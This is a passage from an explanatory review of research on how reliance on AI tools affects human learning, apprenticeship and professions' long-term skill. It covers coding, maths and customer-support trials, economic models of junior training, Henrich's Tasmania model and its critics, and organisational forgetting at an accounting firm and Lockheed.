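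The trial also covers only a small part of learning a trade. It lasted about an hour, and nobody retested the programmers later. They received a flat fee and didn't need Trio for their jobs. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, but according to the paper more than half had at least seven years' coding experience. The trial therefore shows that people who can already program learn less about a new library when AI helps them, but not what happens to people who have used AI since they began programming. Shen and Tamkin expect the effect to be larger with AI agents, which write code with less human involvement than a chat assistant.

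### Practising maths with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, about fifty classes spent four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023 on topics that made up roughly 15 per cent of the term's maths. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another also had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third had a tutor built on the same model. The tutor drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

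In the practice sessions, pupils with the chatbot got grades 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor got grades 127 per cent higher. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group's grades were 17 per cent lower than those of pupils who had practised without it, while the tutor group did about as well as those pupils. A school that looked only at practice work would have ranked both AI tools well above textbooks. Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that the tutor avoided the harm but did not measurably improve what pupils could do by themselves.

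The tutor differed from the chatbot in both its hints and its input from teachers, so the trial cannot show which difference protected the pupils. The trial also covered one subject in one school, used a 2023 model, and did not follow the pupils for years to see whether they caught up.

Liu and colleagues got a similar result with adults recruited online. In their first experiment, people practised 12 fraction problems with or without AI and then did three more without it. The AI group solved 57 per cent of the final problems, compared with 74 per cent for the others. The experiment also shows how assisted scores can mislead researchers. The team had excluded anyone who got fewer than three practice problems right, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but left many of them in the AI group, where they could copy the answers. In a second experiment, the team selected people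 by an unaided pretest instead. The AI group then solved 71 per cent and the others 77 per cent, a smaller but still statistically significant gap.

The people without AI had practised more by the time of the test, and Liu and colleagues think the AI users had also become less willing to persevere. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation because the session was so short. In the second experiment, the AI group skipped slightly more of the final problems, but the difference could have been chance. It was clearer among people who said they had mainly used the AI to get answers. They skipped 13 per cent of the problems, compared with 7 per cent for people who never had AI.

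The same people solved only 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent. This gap may reflect differences between the people rather than how they used the AI. Those who had the AI but reported not using it solved 89 per cent, compared with 77 per cent in the group that never had it. Both groups had practised unaided, so AI can hardly explain the difference. The people who ignored the AI were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with, and an easy three-question pretest did not detect this. Similar differences could also explain some of Shen and Tamkin's results for different uses of the assistant.

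In some studies, learners have gained from AI. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those with no help. Help written by human tutors produced gains that did not differ significantly from ChatGPT's. The comparison with no help favoured the AI more than Bastani's did, because her pupils without AI still had their textbooks and notes.

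### Customer support during software outages

The best evidence that workers can learn from AI comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose firm gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies during live conversations. On average, the agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour. Newer and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality. The most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

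Technical faults sometimes shut the assistant down, providing an unplanned test of how agents worked without it. During these outages, agents who had been using it were still more productive than before they got it, apparently because they had learned something from its suggestions. Tsipursky notes that the less experienced agents had also begun to communicate more like the strong ones.

In one respect this is a better test than a quiz or an exam, because the agents were doing their real jobs and could not prepare. But they still used the assistant between outages, so the test cannot show what they would remember a year after losing it. Some of the improvement may also have come from ordinary experience, which is hard to separate from what they learned from the assistant when many of them were new. The study also covers only one firm and one kind of work.

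The researchers measured the slight fall in quality among the best agents while the assistant was on, so it is not evidence that those agents lost skill. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar result from a large randomised experiment at the online retailer Alibaba. Customer ratings rose most for the agents who started with the lowest ratings and fell for those who started with the highest. The best agents may have accepted suggestions worse than what they would have written themselves. Only a test without the assistant could show whether they had also become worse at writing their own replies.

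### Why some people learn and others lose

Part of the explanation is that pupils who copied an answer and programmers who left the coding to AI skipped the thinking that would have taught them something. Other kinds of effort don't seem to help. Some of Shen and Tamkin's programmers typed out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it in, and did no better on the quiz. Those who repeatedly had the assistant fix their code took the longest and learned the least.

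The support agents did not have to write their own replies either, but they appear to have learned from the assistant's. This may be because an agent who sees a tactful way to calm an angry customer can use it again the next day, with or without the assistant, whereas a pupil can't reuse the answer to one fraction problem on the next and needs the method. When the tool's output is a good example of the skill, people can learn by imitating it, much as an apprentice does.

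Feedback probably matters as well. Tsipursky suggests that support agents learn because they can adapt a suggested reply, see how the customer reacts, and handle the next case. Programmers get feedback when their code fails to run, but an assistant that writes working code removes most of those failures. A doctor who misses an adenoma usually gets no feedback, because nothing on the screen shows it was there. This might make it hard for doctors to notice that their colonoscopy skills are declining. It could also make AI a useful teacher if doctors searched first and the tool then showed them what they had missed.

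The user's existing skill also affects the result. Less skilled support agents had more to learn from the assistant, and it was the less experienced Norwegian doctors who found more polyps with the tool. Experts have less to gain from a tool that does roughly what they already do, and they have an established skill that they may neglect. But beginners do not always benefit, as the open chatbot left Bastani's pupils worse off even though they had plenty to learn. Beginners seem to need both a tool that provides knowledge they lack and a task that makes them use that knowledge.

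None of these studies varied effort, feedback and prior skill separately, so this explanation is a hypothesis that fits the results. A manager can still use it to judge a particular tool by asking what a trainee must work out before seeing the AI's answer, and how the trainee would find out that their attempt was wrong.

### From individuals to generations

None of these studies measured a loss between generations. Liu's sessions lasted about 15 minutes, Shen and Tamkin's about an hour, and the Polish comparison covered six months. The Norwegian trial ran for more than three years but followed the same 13 doctors. The accounting study examined a firm that lost software it had relied on for over a decade, but the software did not involve AI, and the people tested already worked there.

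To detect a loss between generations, researchers would have to compare people who trained before a tool arrived with people who trained after it, testing both groups at the same career stage and without AI. They could not estimate this loss by adding up short-term effects, because those effects may fade or grow. A pupil who does badly in one exam may catch up, or may fall further behind because later topics depend on the one he missed. Testing working doctors after taking away their AI tools would also miss any skill that only their successors had failed to learn.

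*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) comes closer to comparing generations. It finds that newer competitive programmers practise differently from earlier ones, in a way consistent with AI help. AI adoption by established programmers does not explain the shift. But the paper does not claim to show that AI caused it, and the new way of practising isn't necessarily worse.

Teachers also pass skills from one generation to the next. In spring 2025, some of Bastani's colleagues ran an experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a chain of private schools in Turkey. FutureEd's *From the Field* reports that pupils became less engaged when their teachers relied on AI. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, thinks the teachers used it to produce lesson plans and homework with very little input of their own. The result suggests that AI can affect learners who never use it themselves, although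 engagement is not a measure of skill.

AI companies have detailed records of what people do with their tools, but these do not show whether users could do the same work alone. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) proposes linking the records, with users' consent, to separate tests of what people can do unaided. Researchers would also vary whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation. Fan argues that current measurements cannot show whether AI is eroding skill formation across a population.

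Such a study would need people who do not use AI, and they are becoming hard to find. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 per cent of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, with stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. Shen and Tamkin had to move to another recruitment platform, where they could record participants' screens.

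## Checking whether beginners still learn from experts

A profession can lose a skill even if none of its members gets worse at it, because they eventually retire and their successors may never have learned it. Detecting this loss early requires looking at how beginners get to work alongside experts, which in most occupations is through junior jobs.

### Learning surgery beside a robot

Hospitals were using surgical robots well before the current wave of AI, so a researcher has already watched a new generation train on them. Matt Beane, who studies technology management at the University of California, Santa Barbara, spent more than two years observing hundreds of robotic and traditional operations at five American hospitals, and interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 more (Beane, 2018).

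In traditional open surgery, a senior surgeon needs help from a trainee, who starts by holding tissue out of the way and gradually takes on harder parts of the operation. A surgical robot lets one surgeon control all the main instruments from a console. The senior surgeon no longer needs much help, so trainees operate only when someone chooses to give them the controls, and mostly watch otherwise. Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2018) reports that trainees still learned open surgery by gradually doing more of the work, but that their role in robotic surgery was too small for them to learn enough this way. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that residents (trainee surgeons) "get ten to twenty times less practice."

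A human surgeon still guided every cut, so the robot had not automated the skill the trainees were there to learn, but the surgeon no longer needed a trainee's help. An organisation considering an AI tool should therefore ask whether the tool lets experts work alone, as well as whether it does the juniors' tasks.

A few trainees became competent anyway, through what Beane calls "shadow learning". They specialised in robotic surgery earlier than they were supposed to, and got less general training as a result. They rehearsed away from the operating theatre, for example on simulators, and they operated close to the limit of their ability with little supervision. Because these methods went against the profession's norms, the trainees used them discreetly, which made it hard for others to copy them. Early specialisation may also leave surgeons less prepared to operate by hand, which they sometimes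 have to do when they abandon the robot halfway through an operation.

Beane relied on observation and interviews and did not test the trainees' surgical skill, so the fieldwork cannot show how much worse the others were when they qualified. Hospitals may also have improved their robotic training since. But all of these trainees had jobs, so counting training posts would not have revealed the problem.

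### The evidence on junior jobs

But most research on AI and beginners counts jobs, because payrolls and job advertisements are easier to obtain than records of who taught whom. Researchers call an occupation "exposed" if AI can do many of its tasks. Ide, whose account of novices and experts appeared earlier, reviews the early results, most of which show job prospects worsening for beginners in exposed occupations.

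Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) found that firms adopting generative AI reduced junior employment by 9 per cent relative to other firms, while senior employment was unaffected. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found that early-career employment fell by 16 per cent in relative terms in occupations highly exposed to AI, with no matching fall among senior staff. Other researchers have found fewer entry-level office vacancies in exposed occupations, and similar effects in the United Kingdom. Atkinson and Yamco (2026) found that young workers' share of employment fell in exposed sectors.

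Some of the results Ide cites are less worrying. Johnston and Makridis (2025) found that employment and wages rose for younger workers after AI spread, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the study's data may not be detailed enough. In Brazil, de Souza (2025) found that AI seemed to displace young workers in administration but help them in production. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that Danish workers had widely adopted chatbots and reorganised their tasks, with little measurable effect on earnings. Danish beginners could still be affected, because the earnings of people in work can stay the same while employers hire fewer newcomers.

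The fall in junior hiring may also have causes other than AI. Central banks raised interest rates steeply in 2022 and 2023, just as ChatGPT was arriving, and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. Firms that want to cut costs often stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone, so either cause could reduce junior employment without reducing senior employment. According to Ide, the 9 and 16 per cent estimates both hold after controlling for several economic and sectoral trends. This makes the other causes less likely to explain the whole fall, but firms that adopted AI early may also have been the ones that had over-hired.

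Hiring records could separate these causes. If interest rates were responsible, junior hiring should also have fallen in occupations that depend on cheap credit but have little exposure to AI, and it should recover as borrowing gets cheaper. If earlier over-hiring was responsible, the fall should be largest in the firms that grew fastest during the pandemic, whether or not they adopted AI. If AI was responsible, junior hiring should fall after firms adopt it and stay low even after borrowing gets cheaper and firms have finished correcting for over-hiring.

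### Who learns from whom

In Ide's model, every novice stays employed but fewer of them work for the best experts, so even a complete count of junior jobs would not reveal this danger.

In the model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. An expert completes a project of N routine tasks. Machines can do I of them, and novices have to do the other N − I. The project produces *q* × *m*^I × *h*^(N−I), where *q* is the expert's skill, *m* is a machine's productivity and *h* is a novice's lower productivity. By working on the project, each novice acquires exactly the expert's skill level.

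Each project needs more than one novice, so there are too few novices for every expert to run a project. The least skilled experts cannot hire novices at a profit, so they drop out, while the best each train several successors. This makes every generation more skilled than the one before. In the long run, output grows by a factor of (N − I)^θ per generation, where θ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when exceptional experts are more common.

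Novices would pay to work for a top expert because the skill will earn them money later. But they have no savings, and they cannot borrow because a lender can neither verify nor repossess a tacit skill. They can pay only by accepting a low wage, which cannot fall below zero. Ide counts very long hours for modest pay, as in medical residencies and junior jobs in law and finance, as a zero wage in practice. Since the best experts cannot charge more than this, they have far more applicants than places. Ide notes that the consultancy McKinsey accepts 0.6 per cent of its applicants, though he acknowledges that firms also reject people for other reasons.

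If machines then become able to do some of the novices' tasks, output rises immediately, partly because the machines do those tasks better. The top experts also need fewer novices, and those they no longer need go to weaker experts, who can now run projects of their own. But these novices learn less than they would have with the top experts, and later pass on less.

In a made-up example, a profession has three experts, with skills of 4, 2 and 1, and six novices. The two better experts take three novices each, so the next generation has three people with a skill of 4 and three with a skill of 2, an average of 3. If automation reduces each expert's need to two novices, the two left over join the expert with a skill of 1, and the next generation averages 2.33. In both cases, all six novices have jobs and learn everything their mentor can teach.

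Ide also plots an example using values he chose rather than measured. Each expert starts with 1.7 novices, automation reduces this to 1.2, machines are twice as productive as novices, and θ is 0.5. With these values, his formula gives output that is immediately 68 per cent higher than without automation, 41 per cent higher after one period and 19 per cent higher after two. The advantage is gone after three periods, and after four, output is 16 per cent lower. Ide's discount factor suggests that a period is about ten years, so a government that assessed this technology after a decade would judge it a success.

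Nobody in this model loses a skill. In Ide's case, output grows by about 10 per cent a period with the automation, compared with 30 per cent without it. In the made-up example, the three original experts also had an average skill of 2.33, so automation stops the profession from improving but does not make it worse. The lowest skill in the profession never falls, because novices copy their mentors perfectly and the weakest experts drop out. The model can therefore support a warning about slower progress, but it is not evidence that successors will be unable to do what their predecessors did.

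The top experts have too little reason to prevent the slowdown. When one of them replaces a novice with a machine, the novice loses extra income they would have earned later, and the expert could never have collected all of that income. Ide proves that automation can therefore reduce the total welfare of present and future generations if future income has enough weight.

### When automation gives experts more trainees

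Automation could also have the opposite effect. If it saves experts enough time, they can run more projects at once and may train more novices, even though each project needs fewer. In the made-up example, suppose the best expert can now run two projects with two novices each. Four novices then learn from that expert and the other two learn from the expert with a skill of 2, so the next generation's average skill is 3.33, which is higher than before automation.

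This scale effect must be large to outweigh displacement. If an expert who had three novices on each project now needs only two, the expert must run 50% more projects to train the same number. Each project must therefore take a third less time to supervise. That will not happen if the expert's time is simply the sum of the time spent on each task, because removing one of three novices saves at most a third of the time, and checking the machine's work uses up some of that saving. The scale effect can outweigh displacement only if the machines are much more productive than novices and also make the rest of the project easier to supervise. Ide thinks the early employment evidence fits displacement better.

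In an extended version of the model, automating work that gives novices no useful contact with experts does no harm, and it may help by freeing time. New technology can also create junior tasks, which gives the best experts a reason to hire more people. A mentor with fewer novices may also teach each of them better.

Researchers have not yet tracked where junior workers have gone as a result of AI. Ide cites press reports that some graduates are joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, but these are anecdotes. There is better evidence that a first job matters. Oyer (2006) found that economists who graduated into a weak academic job market started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive researchers for years afterwards. Arellano-Bover (2024) found that Spanish workers whose first employer was larger earned more in the long run, apparently in part because they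 developed more skill there. Emanuel and colleagues (2026) found that young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. These studies support the link between placement and skill, but none is about automation.

### Whether training still pays

Ide's experts always want some novices. Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo, two economists, ask whether an expert would still want an apprentice at all.

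The economist Gary Becker observed that firms have a reason to avoid training people, since a rival can hire them away as soon as they are useful. Garicano's essay *The AI Becker problem*, published in Silicon Continent, explains that employers get around this by having juniors bring in income while they learn. A law firm, for example, can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses that income and needs another reason to train the associate.

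Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, work out when the bargain between master and apprentice survives. As in Ide's model, the apprentice cannot pay in cash or make a binding promise to pay later. The master therefore passes on knowledge slowly and profits from the apprentice's work in the meantime. AI makes the apprentice's simple work less valuable, but it can also make a trained person more valuable. Rayo described these opposing effects to Kellogg Insight (2026) as "a race between the two".

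The result depends on the ratio of the value a trained graduate produces with AI to the value AI produces alone. If the ratio is above Euler's number, *e* (about 2.72), apprenticeships are certain to be at least as profitable for the master as they were before AI. For example, if AI alone produces work worth 100 and a graduate using it produces work worth 300, the ratio is 3, which is above the threshold. Below the threshold, AI already supplies the more basic knowledge, so the master has less left to sell and training gets shorter. Further advances in AI could then make apprenticeships collapse.

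A better AI can raise or lower the ratio. If AI's own output in this example doubled to 200 and the graduate's rose by half to 450, the ratio would fall to 2.25 even though the graduate had become more productive. An employer applying the rule would also have to choose what to measure, because in a retitled version of the paper Garicano and Rayo instead compare the trained graduate with a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. The threshold is still *e*, but a ratio calculated under one definition can't be used to apply the rule under the other.

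These results concern only whether training is profitable. Training can happen even when it isn't, because hospitals, universities and armies train people partly for other reasons, and a government can pay for protected training places. The condition is most useful for commercial firms that expect juniors to cover their own costs.

### Knowledge that everyone stops adding to

People also learn from what their community has found out. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) examine what might happen to this shared knowledge if AI agents gave everyone good personal advice.

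*AI and Collective Knowledge* (MIT Stone Center, 2026) presents a model in which a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own circumstances. Someone deciding how to invest, for example, needs to know how shares differ from government bonds and how the economy is doing, but also how much risk they can bear and when they will need the money. People usually learn both kinds of knowledge together, and as they do, they add a little to the general knowledge available to everyone. Nobody considers that contribution when deciding how hard to study, since most of the benefit goes to other people.

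An AI agent that gives accurate advice about the investor's own case reduces the investor's reason to study. If the investor stops studying, their contribution to the general stock of knowledge also stops. Acemoglu and colleagues find that this stock can eventually vanish if the advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply enough in response. This is an absolute loss, unlike the slowdown in Ide's model. Beyond a certain point, more accurate AI can also leave people worse off overall. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help, and make a collapse less likely.

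The MIT Stone Center derives a drastic policy from the analysis, with a temporary moratorium on agentic AI while people rebuild the shared stock, then a permanent cap on AI's accuracy. This policy would deliberately give people worse advice, which is hard to justify without evidence that the collapse is under way.

The model may also be a poor description of a real society. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that it consists of identical cohorts who each make a single choice of effort, with no overlap between generations and no differences in what people want. Robbins argues that its results about stability would change if it included the older people who, according to evolutionary anthropology, help to sustain the young. Leaving out differences in what people want is a serious flaw, because some people go on studying a subject for pleasure or pride however good the machines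 get, and a few of them may be enough to preserve it. The result also depends on people being the source of general knowledge. AI systems that made discoveries and published them would add to that knowledge too, though fewer people would understand what they added.

### Losing a skill outright: Tasmania

The best-known model of how a population could lose practical skills is about toolmakers in prehistoric Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had only about 24 tools. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers.

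Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that Tasmanians had lost some of these skills because too few people were left to learn from one another. The clearest archaeological evidence is the disappearance of bone tools. At the Rocky Cape site, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 about 4,000 years ago, and none by about 3,500 years ago. Henrich does not assume that Tasmanians were less able than other people.

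In the model, each member of a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most copies fall short, but a few people get lucky or improve on what they saw. The average skill, *z*, changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, so it is large for skills that are hard to imitate, and β is how much the results vary between learners. N is the number of people who can learn from each other, and ln N is its natural logarithm. The best of N people is expected to be β ln N above the average, which gives the next generation something better than average to copy. The constant 0.577 comes from the assumed shape of the distribution, in which a few unusually good results pull the average above the typical copy.

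Gains and losses cancel, and the skill holds steady, when N equals a critical number, e^(α/β − 0.577). Mesoudi's *Model 9*, a programming tutorial that rebuilds the model, derives the same formula. If α is 7 and β is 1, the critical number is about 616. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 people who could learn a given craft from one another, so they would have slowly improved this skill. If α is 9 instead, the critical number is about 4,550, and a group of 1,000 would lose about 1.5 units of skill every generation. This difference could explain why Tasmanian stone tools improved somewhat while bone tools disappeared.

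The equation has some bearing on modern professions. Because N enters through its logarithm, halving the number of practitioners reduces skill by the same amount per generation, 0.69β, whether there were 10,000 or 100. AI could also change α and β. A tool that helps experts explain what they do would lower α and make the skill easier to keep. But if everyone follows the same suggestions, β may fall too, and there will be fewer lucky improvements to copy. With α still at 7, halving β raises the critical number of practitioners from 616 to about 675,000.

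That enormous jump also limits how the formula can be used, because a modest error in either value changes the answer a thousandfold. Henrich had no measured values for real skills, although he hoped experiments would provide some. The formula can show which changes would make a loss more likely, but nobody can use it to calculate how many surgeons or engineers a country needs.

### The dispute over Tasmania

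Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, rejects both the model and the history. Read argues that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for their work, and that people drop a skill more often because they have changed how they get food or found another technology than because they have run out of experts to imitate. On this view, making the missing tools is like working out square roots by hand, a skill hardly anyone needs any more.

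Henrich had tried to answer a similar argument in 2004 by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, which is colder and had much the same food. The Fuegians used nets, bows and sewn clothing, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had kept in touch with larger groups to the north. The comparison makes it harder to believe that such tools were useless in a cold coastal climate, but a single pair of islands cannot show that population caused the difference.

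Read also objects that real learners do not seek out the most skilled person in the whole population. Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, replies that this unrealistic assumption works against his conclusion, because if people could copy only the best person nearby, the pool of people to learn from would be smaller and losses more likely. As evidence that Tasmanians were in contact with one another, he notes that hunting with dogs spread quickly across the island after Europeans introduced dogs. Read answers in *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model* that the mathematics is sound but the model still conflicts with what anthropologists observe among hunter-gatherers.

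A decade later, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, challenged the Tasmanian evidence more directly. They say that bone points are the only type of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make. The maker broke a long bone and rubbed the end against something rough. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which were harder to make. This undermines the model, which predicts that people lose their hardest skills first.

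Vaesen and colleagues also cite studies showing that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents. In their simulations, the link between population size and skill disappears if children copy only a parent, or if everyone copies the most common behaviour. Henrich's 2004 paper includes a version of his model in which most people learn from their parents and only some copy the best person. Skill changes more slowly in that version, but the critical number stays the same. Both results can be right, since Henrich's requires at least a few people to learn from someone outside their family. But his equation also implies that children who learn from their parents lose no skill on average, which is a strange assumption in a model of imperfect copying.

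A population can also respond to a loss of skill. Vaesen and colleagues imagine people who used to catch 100 fish a day with nets and now catch 90. These people might practise more, eat other things or accept the smaller catch. In Henrich's account, they switch to a simpler method.

Broader tests have given mixed results. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues compared 40 farming and herding groups in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013) and found that larger groups had more varied and more complex tools. Collard later criticised the population explanation in a review with Vaesen. They counted eight studies that had tested population size against at least one other cause, and only two supported the population explanation. Larger societies also have more specialists, who practise one craft intensively, and neither of those two studies allowed for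 this. In a paper-plane experiment by Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, reported in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), the smaller groups improved most.

Tasmania is therefore a poor precedent for a coming loss of skill. The weaker idea that imperfect teaching can erode a difficult skill when few people have it is still plausible, and some later models suggest where to look for this. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* finds that a large population can hold more knowledge by dividing it among specialists, but a small population keeps more if people do not specialise. In *Modelling effects of inter-group contact*, even occasional contact with larger groups gives a population more tools. A few specialists spread across rival firms that never share staff would have both disadvantages, since they would be specialising in a small population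 and have little contact with other groups.

### Data that would tell the models apart

The models predict different things, so suitable records could show which of them, if any, applies to a particular profession.

| Model | What should happen if it is right | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Ide | The best experts train fewer people in total, and the displaced juniors go to weaker mentors | Job histories that link each junior to a firm and a mentor |
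| Garicano and Rayo | Training gets shorter or stops where a graduate adds little to what AI can do alone | Length and terms of training, and the output of graduates and of AI alone |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | People study less as AI's advice improves, and contribute less to common knowledge | Time spent learning, contributions to public sources, and tests of general knowledge without AI |
| Henrich | Small or isolated groups lose difficult skills and keep easy ones | Tests of successive cohorts without AI, in specialities of different sizes |

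A fall in test scores would count against Ide's model, in which skill keeps growing at a slower rate, but it would not by itself show which of the other three was right. The most informative test would compare juniors who had the same mentor, or equally skilled mentors, before and after the tool arrived. In Ide's model, each mentor's juniors learn as much as before, and the average rises more slowly only because fewer juniors work for the best mentors. If juniors learn less under equally good mentors, the cause is more likely to be lost practice, as with Beane's trainee surgeons, or less effort.

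An employer would also respond differently to the two findings. If good mentors still teach well but have too few beginners, the employer needs to place more beginners with them. If the beginners are already there but mostly watch, adding more would achieve little, and the mentors would have to hand some of their work over to them.

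## Estimating whether successors could rebuild AI or work without it

If an AI system disappeared, some people would have to do its work by hand, and others might have to build a new one. These jobs need different skills, so a society could keep one ability and lose the other. For example, an accountant who can prepare a tax report unaided may know nothing about making chips. A few organisations have had to work without automation they relied on, but nobody has yet had to rebuild AI. Estimates of how hard that would be have to draw on evidence from factories that slowed down or stopped, and on who understands the parts of an AI system today.

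### An accounting firm without its software

In 2015 an accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees dropped the program that managed its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, vehicles and machinery. Its managers wanted a single system for all their accounting, but the replacement could not manage fixed assets. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that experienced accountants struggled to do the work by hand. The researchers had gone to the firm to ask about automation in general.

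Fixed assets lose value as they age, and accountants spread that loss over several years as depreciation. In Finland, where the firm is based, a company may depreciate an asset by different amounts in its accounts and for tax. Someone has to track the difference each year, because a mismatch that builds up is hard to trace later. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn mainly by doing the job. The old program did nearly all of this work, though it followed fixed rules and was not AI in the current sense. Users entered an asset's cost and depreciation method, and the program produced a report that looked just like the tax office's form.

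Some months after the switch, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets did not match. Nobody had been allocating the depreciation differences. The old program had done it automatically, and the accountants hadn't known it needed doing, so they hadn't asked for the function when the firm was choosing features for the new system. The firm had to bring in consultants from the old program's maker to trace the differences and correct the reports. When the head of the unit asked one accountant where some figures in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the program's report.

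Nobody had noticed the loss because the program worked so well. The tax agency's queries, once routine, almost stopped. When one arrived, the program had usually supplied an explanation that the accountant could paste into the reply. The accountants rarely opened the feature that explained the program's calculations. The managers had seen some risk and had appointed one accountant to attend outside courses and teach the others, but they only encouraged the rest to take outside courses and never tested them. One accountant remembered not paying attention in the internal sessions, on the assumption that the program would handle any change in the law. The appointed expert disliked the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards.

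Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain this as a vicious circle. People can lighten a burdensome task by getting better at it or by automating it. Automation brings relief sooner, and staff and managers who see its good results conclude that practice is unnecessary. The staff then get worse at the task, which makes doing it themselves even less attractive.

By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. They had studied tax law and the old program's manual, and worked backwards from its spreadsheets to see how it calculated. They could still open old client records in an offline copy. Colleagues in other departments helped them interpret the law, and the managers made outside training compulsory. The accountants also wrote their own manuals. The firm later automated some repetitive steps again, but expected the team to understand them.

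*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, gives the program's length of use as over a decade, while the later and fuller paper gives seven years. Only three of the people interviewed for the earlier paper had worked with both systems, and one of them had never done the job by hand before the program arrived, so she had failed to learn the skill rather than lost it. Nobody tested the accountants before or after, so the case is better evidence of how a loss stays hidden than of how large it was.

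There is little comparable evidence. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) argues that organisations wrongly expect human skill to return by itself after they withdraw an AI system, but relies on the same firm as evidence. Another of Frimpong's examples is a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned because it was biased against women. Journalists reported the bias in detail, but no independent account shows the tool's effect on Amazon's recruiters after it was abandoned.

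The firm was also lucky that it was the only one with this problem. The program's maker was still in business, other accountants still did the work by hand, and the Chamber of Commerce still taught it. If a whole profession lost the same AI tool in the same week, its members would all be looking for teachers at once.

### How fast an organisation forgets

Interviews cannot give a rate of loss. Economists have tried to estimate one from factories, where the hours of labour in each finished unit show how efficiently people are working. In the usual model, a fixed share of an organisation's experience fades each month while new output adds to it:

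E(t) = δ × E(t − 1) + q(t − 1)

Here E(t) is experience in month t, counted in units of output, and q(t − 1) is the number of units finished in the month before. The retention rate, δ, is the share of experience that survives each month. If δ is 1, the firm's experience equals its total past output. If δ is lower, recent output counts for more than old output.

In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) fitted this model to the L-1011, an airliner that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. The labour hours per aircraft fell as the workforce learned, and the 112th took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose again even though Lockheed's cumulative output kept growing, which a model without forgetting cannot explain. Yearly output had swung between 4 and 42 aircraft, and Benkard found that the model fitted the data well if Lockheed kept 96 per cent of its experience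 from one month to the next.

This could have happened without any worker forgetting anything. Lockheed laid workers off when orders fell and often could not get them back. Its union contract also gave existing staff first claim on vacancies, so one opening could move as many as ten people out of jobs they had mastered and into jobs they had to learn.

The model implies that people who use AI for most of a task and still do some of it themselves will keep the skill, but at a lower level than if they did the work regularly. A plant that finishes two aircraft a month levels off at 50 aircraft's worth of experience, because at that point the 4 per cent it loses each month equals the two it adds. If it makes one a month instead, it levels off at 25. By Benkard's estimate, halving experience raises the labour needed for each aircraft by about 55 per cent.

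If production stops altogether, the firm keeps 96 per cent of its experience from one month to the next. That leaves 61 per cent after 12 months and 0.7 per cent after ten years.

Others dispute how much Lockheed forgot. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes work by the economists Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had analysed costs at Lockheed's rival McDonnell Douglas. They found that costs at both companies rose only slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. Supervisors and managers had kept working during the strikes, so the organisation had kept some of its knowledge in use. The economists also thought that parts shortages explained much of the rise in costs that others had attributed to forgetting, though they had good records of shortages only for McDonnell Douglas and used a substitute measure for Lockheed. Benkard had found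 that the main Lockheed strike explained little, but had not allowed for shortages.

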